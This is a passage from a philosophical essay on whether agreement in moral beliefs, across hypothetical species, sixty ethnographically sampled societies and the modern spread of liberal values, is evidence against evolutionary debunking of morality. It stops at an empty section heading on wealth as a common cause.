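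Contingency is a claim about what other histories would have produced, so we can test it against the histories of other species. Suppose we treat every frequency from 0 to 100% as equally likely for how often intelligent lineages come to condemn cruelty. The chance that the next lineage will condemn it is then one half. (We leave out our own lineage because its views prompted the question.) Each further lineage that condemns cruelty makes the belief look less like an accident of being human. If bees and octopuses both turn out to condemn it, the chance that the next lineage will do so rises to three quarters, and after ten such lineages it would be eleven twelfths.

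Agreement between species may not answer a debunker who argues from insensitivity, the claim that selection would produce a belief whether or not it is true. Perhaps any species clever enough to hurt others for fun does badly unless its members disapprove of doing so, because cruelty starts feuds and injures useful companions. Selection would then instil the same disapproval in every lineage, even if cruelty were morally indifferent. Each species' condemnation would have a likelihood ratio of 1, so their agreement would be no evidence that cruelty is wrong. This debunker would even have predicted the agreement, since they already think that something dependably produces the belief. Finding the belief in three lineages makes that more likely.

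Some invented numbers show how agreement can weaken one complaint without weakening the other. Suppose that someone who knows only about humans considers three explanations of why humans condemn cruelty. She gives 60% to accident, in which case any other lineage is as likely to approve of cruelty as to condemn it. She gives 30% to common pressure and 10% to recognition of a moral truth, either of which would lead every lineage to condemn it. Each new lineage that condemns cruelty halves the weight of accident and leaves the other two weights unchanged.

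| Other species that agree | Accident | Common pressure | Recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 1 | 43% | 43% | 14% |
| 2 | 27% | 55% | 18% |
| 10 | under 1% | 75% | 25% |

Agreement nearly rules out accident, but common pressure remains three times as likely as recognition however many species agree. Recognition becomes slightly more likely as accident becomes less likely, but its probability can never exceed 25%. If cruelty has a 50% chance of being wrong when recognition isn't the explanation, the agreement of the bees and octopuses raises the overall probability that it is wrong from 55% to 59%, and more species could never raise it above 62.5%.

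### Which complaint does the debunking

How much the three species should reassure anyone depends on which complaint was doing the damage, and philosophers disagree about that.

Mogensen thinks the contingency of our moral intuitions should trouble us, because other beings could have evolved with conflicting ones. We trust our own intuitions without first proving them reliable, he argues, and the mere fact that they are ours is no reason to trust them more than anyone else's. A conflict therefore gives us a reason for doubt, even if the other beings, like Darwin's moral bees, don't exist, because their absence is itself arbitrary. He also argues that the usual debunking arguments confuse two kinds of explanation. Debunkers notice that moral truth plays no part in explaining why moral beliefs were useful to our ancestors, and infer that it plays no part in explaining those beliefs at all.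 Mogensen calls this a fallacy, because a biologist can explain why a trait spread through a population without mentioning how it works in any one animal's lifetime, and both explanations can be correct.

If that is right, bees who agree with us remove a worry and also support our values. Mogensen's argument relies on the principle that another person's moral intuition is always some reason to believe what it supports, and this must apply to intuitions that match ours as well as to those that don't. But he accepts that evidence of unreliability can cancel this reason, and insensitivity, if it is a sound complaint, seems to be such evidence. So on his view, the three species are good evidence only if he has refuted the other debunkers.

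Tomas Bogardus made a related argument in 2016. He wrote that our species might easily have evolved elsewhere, and that the same method of forming moral beliefs might then have led us to beliefs we now consider false. Bogardus thinks that we and those other versions of us would have evidence of the same kind and quality, so neither side could claim an advantage. His argument works only if the alternative history could easily have happened, whereas Mogensen's requires only that nothing except arbitrary circumstance prevented it.

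Klenk (2018), in *Evolution and Moral Disagreement*, replies to both with a dilemma. If history had gone only slightly differently, people would still have believed the basic things that moral realists most want to defend, such as that pain is usually bad and survival is at least somewhat good. If it had gone very differently, they might have rejected even these, but then we would have no reason to treat them as our epistemic peers, people as well placed as we are to judge. One test of a peer is having the same evidence, and if intuitions are evidence, a being that feels good at the thought of killing its children has different evidence from ours. Another test is being equally likely to be right. Klenk argues that a species that disagreed with us about every basic moral belief would fail this too, and its skill at physics would do little to show that it judges moral questions well. A species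 that disagreed about only some basic beliefs might be a peer, but its disagreement would cast doubt only on those beliefs.

The test of equal evidence seems too strict because, as Klenk acknowledges, it may imply that two expert mathematicians with different hunches about an unproved conjecture are not peers. His other test makes it hard to learn from agreement. If a species must share our basic moral beliefs to count as a competent judge, all the competent judges will share them, and their unanimity will reflect only how we chose them. Klenk mentions beings who reach our beliefs despite being shaped by different forces, but he sets them aside because he is looking for disagreement.

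Justin Clarke-Doane, who has compared moral beliefs with mathematical ones, asks whether a belief could easily have been false. As Isserow notes in *Evolutionary Hypotheses and Moral Skepticism* (2019), this is one of several readings of the debunkers' charge. Others are that moral beliefs are unreliable, or that they are insensitive, meaning that we would hold them even if they were false. Clarke-Doane's question matters because insensitivity is hard to apply to morality. Most realists think that basic moral truths are necessary, so that cruelty could no more have been innocent than seven could have been even. If the truth could not have been different, a true belief could have been false only if people had believed something else. The only danger is then that they could easily have done so, and agreement between separate lineages is the best possible answer to it.

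This answer is incomplete, because the debunker wanted a reason to think the belief true, and convergence shows only that the belief, if true, is not a lucky accident. If a man could not possibly weigh anything but seventy kilos, a scale stuck at seventy would always give him the right weight. But if he didn't already know his weight, finding that the scale was stuck wouldn't tell him whether it was right. Likewise, if every intelligent lineage is bound to condemn cruelty, and cruelty is necessarily wrong, then all of them are right and none is right by luck. But if cruelty is not wrong, they are all bound to be mistaken, and their agreement doesn't show which is the case.

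Street's argument would still apply if evolution could have produced only one set of values, because she could ask why that set should match moral truths that had no influence on selection. Some realists answer her by looking for a link between selection and moral truth. David Enoch assumes that survival is at least somewhat good, so values that help creatures survive will tend to promote something good. But cheating and judging oneself too kindly can also help creatures survive, so another lineage might have evolved values that satisfy Enoch's assumption but that he would reject. Convergence would help him by suggesting that evolution can produce only a fairly narrow range of values. It would not support his starting assumption, which a debunker will say is itself a product of selection.

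### What has evolved more than once

Cooperation is a good example of convergent evolution, in which separate lineages develop similar traits. Colonies in which most members help a few to breed evolved separately in termites, ants, several lines of bees and wasps, and the naked mole-rat. Darwin collected less extreme cases, such as pelicans fishing together and baboons turning over a heavy stone together and sharing the insects underneath. He also cited a traveller who found an old, blind pelican so fat that its companions must have been feeding it.

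None of this needs a conscience. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, an animal is altruistic in the biological sense if it improves another's chances of reproducing at a cost to its own, whatever its motives. To care about others for their own sake is a further step, and to judge that one ought to help them is another. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* makes the same point about the mathematical models that Street relies on. The best-known result, Hamilton's rule, is that helping a relative can spread through a population when

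r × B > C,

where B is the benefit to the relative, C is the cost to the helper and r is how closely the two are related. The formula predicts what animals will do and contains nothing about what they believe. It doesn't always predict kindness, either, because for some values of B and C even a parent and its offspring will be in conflict.

Hamilton's rule also shows how one selection pressure can lead to opposite duties. Human siblings share half their genes on average, whatever their sex. Because male bees develop from unfertilised eggs, a worker bee shares about three quarters of her genes with a full sister but only a quarter with a brother. The rule therefore gives a benefit to a brother a third of the weight of the same benefit to a sister, and drones do little for the hive when food is short. So selection for cooperation can make an animal nurse its sisters and drive out its brothers.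 When Cobbe objected that the bees' morality would turn social duty upside down, Darwin answered that the bees' instincts, too, had evolved for the good of the community. If moral beliefs followed such instincts, species might converge on loyalty to the group and still disagree about who may be killed.

Humans are the only species known to have moral beliefs, so nobody has observed separate lineages converging on one. Darwin's account also suggests that a second moral species would be less independent of us than its ancestry implies. If only social animals acquire a conscience, every species with moral beliefs must have faced the problem of living with others. Most octopuses live alone, so the octopuses in the example would first have had to become social, and would then have faced many of the same pressures as our ancestors.

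### A belief that no known pressure explains

Shared selection pressures explain well why species would condemn cruelty to their own companions. An optimist would have a stronger case if all three species also condemned cruelty to animals that could never help them, harm them or tell anyone about it. No known pressure favours that belief, so the debunker can't simply assert that selection would have produced it anyway. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* lists human beliefs that no known pressure favours either, such as that one should avoid eating meat and protect the interests of future generations.

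In the earlier example, this would mean starting common pressure at 2% instead of 30% and adding the difference to accident. Two agreeing species would then raise recognition from 10% to 29%, and ten would raise it to 83%, whereas before it could not exceed 25%. Agreement on such a belief therefore counts against insensitivity as well as contingency. The eyes of octopuses and vertebrates are an encouraging precedent. Their lenses evolved separately, and nobody takes this as a reason to distrust eyes, because both evolved to detect something that was there.

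The optimist also needs to explain how a species could recognise moral truths if selection never favoured doing so. Isserow discusses a proposal by the biologist Francisco Ayala that morality is a by-product of three intellectual abilities: foreseeing the consequences of one's actions, judging some things more desirable than others, and choosing between courses of action. Selection favoured these abilities for other reasons, such as toolmakers' need to imagine how a tool will be used. Many realists think people discover moral truths through general powers of reasoning. Street had objected that any such ability must either match moral truth by a fluke or have evolved to track it, and that the second option is scientifically implausible. Isserow answers that an ability can evolve for making tools and later serve as a foundation for moral reasoning. If so, bees and octopuses that evolved intelligence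 under their own selection pressures might end up with the same foundation. Isserow doesn't think Ayala's account is well established, and criticises it for neglecting the empathy and other emotional capacities that humans share with apes.

A debunker can reply that a belief that brings no benefit may be left over from one that does. Mogensen notes that people condemn incest between siblings even when contraception rules out children, although the danger to children is presumably why the aversion evolved. Disapproval of cruelty to companions might extend to other animals in the same way, and this might happen in every lineage. A debunker can also reply that the agreement may come from intelligence itself. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* suggests that a very general rule against harming others indiscriminately could be a "good trick", a solution that intelligent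 creatures tend to find without any help from their genes, as people everywhere might learn to cover their heads in the sun. The rule would then be widespread because it is useful, even though natural selection didn't produce it.

The debunker can also say that an unknown pressure may exist. Isserow thinks the evidence about how human morality evolved is too thin for us to accept any account of it yet, whether that account helps the debunker or the realist, and that researchers have probably not thought of all the possibilities. Anyone who agrees will hesitate to put the probability of a common pressure as low as 2% just because nobody has described one, since the optimist's numbers depend on how well we know what selection can do.

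The view of Sidgwick's superior bee would be harder to explain away. Suppose that the intelligent bees still felt the old urge to kill their brothers and their hives still benefited from the killing, but they came to condemn it after long argument. The known selection pressure would favour the opposite belief, and the new belief couldn't be explained by its usefulness to the hive. A debunker could say that the bees had only extended to their brothers a sympathy that selection gave them for their sisters. But the debunker would then have to explain why a wish to be consistent led the bees to spare their brothers, when killing their sisters too would have been just as consistent.

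## Moral rules shared by sixty societies

Nobody has found another moral species, but anthropologists have described more than a thousand human societies. If peoples as far apart as the Inuit and the Maasai hold the same moral rules, their agreement looks like evidence from independent sources. Scholars have disputed since 1889 whether such societies are really independent.

### Galton's objection

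In *On a Method of Investigating the Development of Institutions*, the anthropologist Edward Tylor tabulated the marriage customs of about 350 peoples to find which customs went together more often than chance would explain. More than thirty peoples named fathers after their children, so that Mary's father became Ra-Mary. Twenty-two of them also had husbands live with their wives' families, while Tylor expected about eleven by chance. He took such patterns as signs of causes that act on all of humankind.

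The statistician Francis Galton objected that the peoples were not independent. As the encyclopedia entry *Standard Cross-Cultural Sample* explains, Tylor's tables might contain several copies of the same original. If the twenty-two peoples with both customs had inherited or copied them from three earlier peoples, the customs would have come together only three times, which could easily be an accident. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem. The anatomist W. H. Flower added in the same discussion that the units of comparison must be of equal value. If a hundred villages follow one religion's marriage law, counting them as a hundred cases is misleading.

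Drawing societies at random doesn't make them independent, because many of the world's peoples are closely related. White (1990), in *Sampling and Samples*, notes that a random draw picks too many similar societies from regions such as Bantu-speaking Africa. Researchers usually address this by dividing the world into cultural areas and taking one society from each. George Murdock sorted 1,267 societies into about 200 areas, and he and White then chose 186 societies to represent them. A smaller sample, drawn from an archive called the Human Relations Area Files, covers sixty areas.

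White points out that this remedy leaves only one society from each area, so the sample can't show how much societies within an area differ. Statisticians need to know that to calculate a margin of error. Ideas can also spread between distant societies. The anthropologist Andrey Korotayev found that no factor predicts broad regional similarities in social structure better than world religion, and that some of these similarities still follow the borders of the eighth-century caliphates.

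Other researchers draw a family tree of societies, often based on their languages, and count how many times a custom appeared or vanished along the branches. Societies that inherited a custom from the same ancestor then count once. But if a society borrows a custom from neighbours on another branch, the borrowing looks like an independent invention. *Standard Cross-Cultural Sample* reports that even a little borrowing can distort the results of some of these methods.

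### Seven kinds of cooperation

The best-known modern test of whether morality is universal is *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), in which Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse used the sixty-area sample to test a theory they call morality-as-cooperation. The theory holds that morality is a collection of biological and cultural solutions to the recurring problems of living together. They took seven such solutions from game theory, the mathematical study of how one party's best choice depends on what others do. The seven include deference and displays of bravery, which don't sound cooperative. The theory counts them as cooperation because two animals that want the same carcass will usually both do better if the weaker gives way than if they fight, and displays of bravery show which is stronger. They predicted that every society would consider all seven behaviours morally good.

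The archive holds ethnographies, detailed descriptions of a society usually written by an anthropologist who has lived there. It has at least 1,200 pages on each of the sixty societies, including work by at least one trained ethnographer who knew the language and stayed for more than a year. Curry and colleagues collected the paragraphs that the archive's indexers had filed under ethics or norms and added others by keyword search, for a total of 3,460 paragraphs from 603 sources published between 1704 and 2009. Two of the authors read them all and picked out 1,426 as relevant. A third reader, who did not know the hypothesis, then coded these, and the three discussed their differences until they agreed.

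The seven behaviours received 962 moral judgements across 761 paragraphs, and 961 of these judgements were favourable.

| Behaviour | An example from the coding rules | Favourable judgements | Societies (of 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping kin | Caring for a frail relative | 214 | 47 |
| Helping one's group | Siding with the group in a dispute | 127 | 44 |
| Reciprocating | Returning a favour or taking revenge | 151 | 43 |
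| Being brave | Courage in battle | 101 | 32 |
| Respecting superiors | Obeying those of higher rank | 133 | 35 |
| Dividing disputed resources | Splitting a thing instead of fighting over it | 17 | 9 |
| Respecting property | Not stealing | 218 | 54 |

The exception was one ethnographer's report that the Chuuk of Micronesia admired open theft because it showed that the thief was dominant and wasn't afraid of anyone. Seven other paragraphs about the Chuuk describe them as approving of respect for property, so on balance no society rejected any of the seven moral rules.

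The coders found an average of 4.4 of the seven per society, from one among the Somali and the Khasi to all seven among the Hokkien of Taiwan. Curry and colleagues attribute much of the shortfall to thin records, since societies with more paragraphs in the archive also had more of the seven (a correlation of 0.43), though that correlation accounts for less than a fifth of the variation. Still, the absence of a rule from an ethnography is weak evidence that a people lacks it, and none of the paragraphs described a society as indifferent to one of the behaviours. Curry and colleagues concluded that Locke was wrong to think that, for almost any moral rule, there are whole societies that condemn it.

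### Counting words in 256 societies

In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) used a computer to extend the search to 256 societies. They compiled lists of words for each behaviour, such as "clan" for family and "gallant" for bravery, and counted them in 9,653 paragraphs about ethics. Words for most of the seven behaviours appeared in most societies. The results differed little between regions, or between farmers, herders and hunters.

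But a word count can't distinguish approval from disapproval. It gives "helping your family is good" and "helping your family is bad" the same score, as the authors acknowledge, so the larger study can't confirm the finding that 961 of 962 judgements were favourable. The program also overcounted. It marked 579 paragraphs as being about family, while the human readers marked 138, and it found fairness in 58% of the original sixty societies, while the readers found it in 15%. Alfano and colleagues argue that the program probably overcounts by a similar amount in the other 196 societies, and that the seven rules are therefore about as common there as in the original sixty.

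Alfano and colleagues also read some of the paragraphs themselves, which are more informative than the counts. One ethnographer wrote that the !Kung of southern Africa attach no value to fighting and that their heroes are healers. Among the Bedouin, taking an enemy's cattle was an exploit to be proud of. Greek shepherds admired a thief who got away with it, even when he had stolen from them. Pashtun parents encouraged children to steal, and on the island of Wogeo people laughed when boys robbed another village's gardens. The researchers think that in such cases one of the seven values has outweighed another, usually with bravery outweighing property.

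Curry and colleagues had said much the same about the Chuuk. Their theory allows people to condemn a cooperative act when it hinders some larger cooperation, as when thieves loyally help one another rob a bank. The psychologist Paul Bloom, in a comment printed with the 2019 paper, wondered what would count against such a theory. He has utilitarian friends who think kinship has no special moral weight, and some anarchists reject deference. Curry and colleagues replied that they had looked for societies like that and found none. That is a fair answer about societies, but finding no exceptions is easier if every apparent one can count as a clash between two of the seven values.

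### How separate the societies were

Curry and colleagues say that their sample does not completely solve Galton's problem, and the list of peoples supports this. The Hausa, Kurds, Libyan Bedouin, Somali and Wolof live far apart but share Islam, and the Amhara, Serbs and Highland Scots share Christianity. Half the sources date from 1967 or later, by which time missionaries, traders and colonial officials had reached most of the world.

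The seven rules appeared about equally often in all six regions compared. This counts against a recent spread from a single place, which would have left the rules more common near their origin, but not against an origin so old that every society inherited them. A family tree of the societies can't settle the question, because trees are informative about customs that some peoples have and others lack. When every people approves of helping kin, the simplest history is that their common ancestors already did and that no branch ever stopped. If so, this approval arose independently only once among the sixty societies.

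Even so, the descendants of those ancestors changed their languages, gods and marriage customs almost beyond recognition. If a rule that old survived while so much else changed, something probably kept it stable, which is a reason to doubt that it is merely an accident of history.

The people in all sixty societies also belong to one species. Curry and colleagues say that humans descend from primates that have lived in groups for about 50 million years, and that evolution gave people instincts for cooperation, which culture then supplemented. The economist Herbert Gintis, who welcomed the study, traces part of morality to early hunters' weapons. He argues that once any man could kill any other who was asleep, leaders could no longer rule by strength alone and had to persuade people. Bloom complained that Curry and colleagues don't specify which moral judgements are innate and which are learned.

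The number of independent sources depends on how the societies came to share these rules. If approval of helping kin is innate, the sixty societies have a common source, and on this question they are hardly more independent than sixty members of one family. If each society had to learn for itself that it needs people to repay their debts, there may be sixty separate discoveries, but they are discoveries of what works, made by people with the same problem.

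### The people who wrote the reports

The evidence about the sixty societies is secondhand. As Alfano and colleagues note, the archive consists mostly of outsiders' descriptions, in English, of other people's morals. Even if the societies were separate, the reports about them were not fully independent, because their writers belonged to a single profession and read one another's books.

This can have an effect before anyone reads a paragraph. The archive's definition of its ethics category gives loyalty, courage and filial piety as examples of virtues, and cowardice and neglect of kin as examples of breaches. An indexer who follows it will naturally file passages about kinship and bravery under ethics. *Is it good to cooperate?* (Curry 2016), a supplement to the later paper, lists the terms for the keyword search, which paired moral words such as "virtue" and "blame" with words for the seven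 behaviours, such as "loyalty", "revenge" and "thief". That is a sensible way to find out what people think of theft, but it makes the seven behaviours look more prominent in moral life than they would in a search that started from no theory.

Anthropologists have argued about a similar bias in the larger sample of 186 societies. Keith Otterbein thought that too many of its ethnographers were influenced by Murdock's theories of social organisation. White replied that nobody had produced evidence for this since Otterbein first suggested it in 1976, and that such a bias should affect only findings about social organisation. The second point would be less reassuring about a study of morals, because duties to kin and respect for elders are nearly part of social organisation.

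Accounts of a society's morals can depend heavily on the observer, as two ethnographies of the Navajo show. One ethnographer wrote that the Navajo think every debt must be repaid and would hate to accept a favour without giving something in return. Another wrote that they regard help as free, with no moral duty to reciprocate. In his account, a Navajo man who had received help said, "Thanks, you can do it again some day." Perhaps the two met different people, or the same people in different situations, but someone who read only one of the books would have thought the matter more settled than it was.

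The coding rules added to the problem. Curry and colleagues told coders to count the mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as moral approval. But "loyalty" is already a word of praise in English, and it was usually the ethnographer who chose it. If a man gives all the good jobs to his cousins, one ethnographer might call it family loyalty and another might call it nepotism. Under this rule, coders can record the ethnographer's approval as the society's. Curry and colleagues don't say how many of the 961 favourable judgements depend on the rule.

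The coders' disagreements cast doubt on how common each rule is, especially fairness, but hardly at all on the near-total absence of condemnation. They disagreed about whether a paragraph contained a moral judgement, but never about whether the judgement was favourable. Before they discussed their differences, the agreement between the authors' codes and the third reader's was 0.58, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. For fairness, meaning the division of disputed resources, it was only 0.14, because the third reader had included sharing of every kind.

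The formula for the effective number of sources gives a rough idea of how much shared observers could weaken the evidence. If we assume, for illustration, that common training and language give the errors in any two societies' reports a correlation of 0.1, sixty societies count as about 8.7 independent ones. Increasing the sample to 256 societies raises the figure only to 9.7. A few accounts by the people themselves, in their own languages, might add more evidence than another two hundred ethnographies.

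### What they agreed about

The categories were broad enough to hide much disagreement. Both taking revenge and forgiving someone who apologises counted as reciprocity. A society that expects a man to kill his brother's murderer and one that expects him to accept an apology would therefore count as agreeing. Societies divide on the narrower question of whether kin may or must take vengeance. Curry and colleagues cite a survey of 168 societies in which 90 considered it legitimate and only 38 considered it a duty.

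Asking whether a behaviour is good or bad also leaves out how much it matters. The authors had the impression that some societies put family before the wider group and others did the reverse, but they couldn't measure this. The philosopher David Wong, commenting on the paper, gave an example from within Confucianism. Confucius said that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, while the later Confucian Xunzi said that a son should follow what is right rather than his father. Both men valued family and justice, so the study would have recorded no disagreement between them.

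Agreement on a yes-or-no question is weak evidence, and weaker still if hardly anyone could have answered no. It is hard to imagine a society that thinks it wicked to be a loving mother. It would be much more surprising if sixty societies ranked the seven values in the same order, because there are 5,040 possible orders.

Bloom objected that people everywhere moralise sex and the treatment of the dead, which the study did not cover. A survey of about ninety countries that Curry summarises suggests that this omission made societies seem to agree more than they do. Differences between countries accounted for 9% of the variation in people's views on cooperative matters such as lying, but 22% on reproductive matters such as homosexuality. In their reply to Bloom, Curry and colleagues hypothesised that sexual morality may also be about cooperation, with monogamy as a way of sharing out partners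 and adultery as a broken contract, but they left these ideas for later research.

### Why a debunker welcomes the result

Suppose that the agreement is real, at least for rules as general as "help your family" and "repay what you owe". Curry and colleagues explain it by a common pressure, the problems of cooperation that every society faces, and they don't need to assume that any of the seven behaviours is actually good. Game theory predicts that people will praise those who return favours, whether or not returning favours has moral value. This explanation gives debunkers a very strong causal premise, supported by evidence from sixty societies.

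If common pressure is the right explanation, moral emphasis should also vary with the problems people face. Neither study tested this, but *Market exposure and human morality* (Enke 2023) did, using the folktales of 943 pre-industrial peoples. Trade with strangers works better if people are fair to those outside their own circle. Where a people's folktales mentioned trade and money more often, they also gave more weight to general values such as justice and tolerance, relative to values such as family and obedience. The correlation was modest, at 0.22 after adjustments, but the link held between peoples who lived within 100 kilometres of each other. Enke addressed Galton's problem by allowing for similarities among peoples within each of 75 language subfamilies. He also used old trade routes and local ecology to look for signs that markets had changed morals and not only the reverse. He calls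 this evidence tentative, and his method, too, counts words without checking whether a story presents a value favourably.

Where admiration for theft depends on who the victim is, common pressure explains it better than recognition does. If people had simply recognised that theft wrongs its victim, we would expect them to condemn theft from anybody. If they condemn theft because it would wreck their own community, they have less reason to mind when the victim lives elsewhere. The Bedouin took pride in raiding an enemy's herd, and the boys of Wogeo robbed another village. The coding rules for the sixty societies allowed for this double standard by counting a ban on stealing "from your group at least" as respect for property. Not every case fits, because Pashtun children also stole from each other.

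The coders found praise for respecting superiors in 35 societies and for dividing disputed resources in nine. Even if fairness was harder to spot, someone who treats agreement as evidence of moral truth has to accept it as evidence for obedience and for favouring one's own group, as well as for kindness to relatives. A realist who wants to keep some of the seven rules and explain the others away will need a reason to trust the societies about kindness to relatives but not about obedience. Her values will then depend on that reason rather than on the agreement.

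### If morality is cooperation

Some people would reject the choice between common pressure and recognition. Curry and colleagues wrote in their reply to the commentators that moral judgements seem to be about something objective "because cooperation is an objective reality". Some things promote it and others do not, whether we like it or not. They were explaining why morality feels objective, but one can go further and say that to be morally right is to solve problems of cooperation. Copp has a similar theory, on which moral truth depends on the rules that let a society meet its needs.

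If working is what makes a moral rule right, the agreement is evidence. Rules that last tend to work, since a society that honoured cheats and punished people for paying their debts would soon have trouble getting anyone to lend. Each society's approval is therefore more likely when the rule is right than when it isn't, so its likelihood ratio is above 1. The sixty societies faced similar problems, and their agreement indicates which rules solve them, much as a hull shape shared by many fishing villages suggests that it suits the sea they fish.

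No survey can show that morality consists in cooperation. Curry and colleagues asked in their title whether it is good to cooperate, and they found that people think it is. Concluding that those people are right requires first accepting the theory that morality consists in cooperation, and Street would say that this theory appeals to us only because the same pressures shaped our intuitions about it.

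A solution can also be stable without being just. In the game theory that Curry and colleagues use, one way to settle a dispute is to divide the goods according to bargaining power, so the shares are equal only if both sides are equally strong. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban, psychologists commenting on the paper, described an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as the other. That player thought it fairer to divide the earnings by work done, while the other thought an equal split was fairer. Curry and colleagues replied that their theory predicts this, because people prefer whichever form of cooperation benefits them most. If so, the rules that last may be the ones that suited the people with the power to insist on them, and a rule of obedience could last for centuries because the people it harmed lacked the power to change it.

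Outsiders pose another problem. If right and wrong are about cooperation, it isn't obvious why a tribe was wrong to raid another it never cooperated with. A defender can answer that both tribes would have done better at peace, so the raiders failed to solve a larger problem of cooperation. That seems the right answer for such a theory, but it means people who had learned from long experience how to treat their neighbours could still be badly wrong about how to treat everyone else. Their agreement would be good evidence about what villagers owed each other but poor evidence about what they owed strangers.

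## The worldwide shift to liberal values

Some of the peoples in those studies admired men who robbed or raided their neighbours. Over the last few centuries, opinion about outsiders has changed in most of the world. People once called conquerors "the Great" and treated slavery as ordinary. Today slavery is illegal in every country, most colonies have become independent, and women can vote almost everywhere. The older agreement about kin and debts probably reflected what a village needs to survive. Agreement on the newer values may be better evidence of moral truth, because people reached it by giving up flattering ideas about their own groups that had lasted for thousands of years.

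### Huemer's argument from moral progress

In earlier work, Michael Huemer showed how witnesses with no credibility of their own might support a claim by agreeing. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, Huemer (2016) defends moral realism by arguing that the world is becoming more liberal because liberal values are correct. He uses "liberal" for the broad outlook that people are moral equals, that individuals deserve respect, and that gratuitous violence and coercion are wrong. He thinks nearly every ethicist today is a liberal in this sense, though illiberal views dominated most of history.

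Huemer says opinion has moved in the liberal direction in nearly every country on nine issues: war, murder, slavery, democracy, women's suffrage, racial segregation, torture, execution and colonies. Aristotle considered hunting people for slaves a just branch of war. In 1300, about 35 in every 100,000 Europeans were murdered each year, compared with about 3 now. As late as 1804, a sitting American vice president killed a former Treasury secretary in a duel over disparaging remarks. Huemer finds it hard to think of an issue on which opinion has moved the other way.

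Genes change too slowly to explain the shift to liberal values. American opinion about segregation, for example, changed within a generation. If liberal values had always helped people to reproduce, they should have appeared long before recorded history. If they never helped, natural selection can explain why people used to be illiberal but not why they stopped. And if they began to help only recently, liberals must have had more children than their opponents, which nobody has observed.

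Culture can change fast enough, but Huemer thinks that cultural explanations require too much coincidence. If slavery ended because it didn't suit industrial economies, something else must have made people want votes for women, and something else again must have made war look less glorious, all in country after country at about the same time. If the nine issues had moved independently, each equally likely to go either way, the chance of all nine moving in the same direction would have been 1 in 256.

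Huemer's own explanation is that people have a limited ability to see moral truths by reasoning, as they see mathematical ones, but that bias and custom usually get in the way. In each generation, a few people who are slightly less biased than the rest recognize slightly more of these truths and persuade others, and the next generation of reformers starts from there. John Locke defended tolerance for other religions but couldn't extend it to atheists, and later reformers did. Huemer argues that if moral beliefs tend to become more accurate, and if people tend to abolish what they think unjust, one could have predicted that an unjust practice such as slavery would eventually end. He doesn't suppose that the injustice of slavery acted on anyone like a physical force.

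Huemer also argues, against debunkers, that liberal values oppose the attitudes culture and evolution would lead us to expect, such as thinking one's own group superior, admiring successful conquest and punishing unfaithful wives savagely. An optimist about the bees and octopuses would want them to agree on a belief that no known pressure favours, and Huemer thinks humanity has been converging on a whole set of such beliefs.

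### Neckties and parliaments

In *Contra Huemer On Morals* (Alexander 2015), a dialogue by the blogger Scott Alexander, one character compares the spread of liberal values to that of neckties. He says that hardly anyone used to wear a tie and that important people in France, Russia, China and Nigeria now do, yet nobody concludes that ties are the objectively correct fashion. The other character objects that the comparison would work only if a dozen civilisations had taken up ties independently. The first replies that they didn't take up liberal values independently either, and asks whether India's two-chamber parliament really had nothing to do with Britain's.

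The philosopher Jeroen Hopster made this objection in 2020 as the first of three steps in a reply to Huemer. Societies influenced one another. The American Revolution set a precedent for the French, and India's independence movement inspired others. The issues also influenced one another. Slavery was often a racist institution, so attacks on slavery were often attacks on racism too, and American campaigners for racial and for sexual equality borrowed each other's appeals to rights. These influences make the shared direction of change much less of a coincidence. If Huemer's nine issues really form three groups that each move as a block, the chance that they all move the same way is one in four.

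Hopster's clearest example of contact is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948. Governments negotiated a single text, just after a war that had given them all the same reasons to want one. Much of Africa was still under colonial rule and had no vote. The declaration shows what many governments were willing to endorse together, but not that they reached the same conclusion independently.

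Contact between populations would matter less if argument had persuaded them. Michael Smith claimed in 1994 that moral argument tends to bring people to agree, giving slavery as an example of a settled dispute, and that the best explanation is that they are converging on moral truths. Hassan (2019) replies in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* that people often come to agree for reasons unrelated to the quality of an argument. In a 1936 experiment by Muzafer Sherif, people in a dark room watched a stationary spot of light that seemed to move. They reported very different movements when alone, but their reports converged once they had to describe what they saw to a group.

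Rulers can also produce agreement. Under early Islamic states, Hassan notes, non-Muslims kept legal protection if they paid a special tax, which gave them a good reason to convert, and their descendants came to hold the new values sincerely. German armies and Christian wealth gave tenth-century Danish nobles reasons to convert too. Hassan argues that Smith and Huemer can't assume liberal values spread differently and need a detailed history of how people changed their minds, though he doesn't try to prove that these values spread this way.

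### How many countries abolished slavery?

Abolition is the natural place to start such a history because the legal change is complete. Huemer gives abolition dates for 49 countries, but we can't tell from the dates alone how many of them decided for themselves.

One decision could end slavery in many places. In 1833 the British Parliament voted to abolish it in most of the empire, including what are now Jamaica, Barbados, Mauritius and at least ten other countries. Counting each of them as a separate abolition would repeat the mistake that Galton found in Tylor's marriage tables. Colonial governments later outlawed slavery in much of Africa, and some European powers had offered its suppression as a reason for conquest.

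Other countries acted under pressure. British warships were seizing slave ships in Brazilian waters when Brazil banned the import of slaves in 1850. But slavery itself continued there until 1888, and by then Brazil had a large abolitionist movement of its own, so its abolition was partly a response to foreign pressure and partly homegrown. Even the campaigns in Britain and the northern United States were not really separate, since Quakers on both sides of the Atlantic had been exchanging letters and pamphlets for decades. Haiti is the best candidate for a separate beginning. Enslaved people there revolted in 1791, more than forty years before Parliament's vote, and won their freedom by force, though they did so during the French Revolution and had heard its slogans.

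An exact count is impossible because so many cases are mixed. But the number of societies that turned against slavery without help, orders or threats from another society is certainly far below 49 and may be only a handful.

The timing of abolition is also hard for Huemer to explain. People had argued against slavery long before any large movement formed to end it. Hopster draws on Nigel Pleasants, who found that abolitionists succeeded only once the market economy offered wage labour as a workable alternative. If seeing that slavery was wrong had been enough to end it, it should have ended sooner. Alexander makes a similar point about the United States, where opponents of slavery lived mostly north of the land that could grow cotton, so they were not turning down the profits that slavery offered the South.

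A moral realist can accept all this, because people judge a practice more honestly when they no longer profit from it, just as a doctor who has sold her shares in a drug company may judge its trials more fairly. But the same history also fits the view that there were no moral truths to discover, and that people simply acted on their compassion once they had little to lose by it.

### Wealth as a common cause

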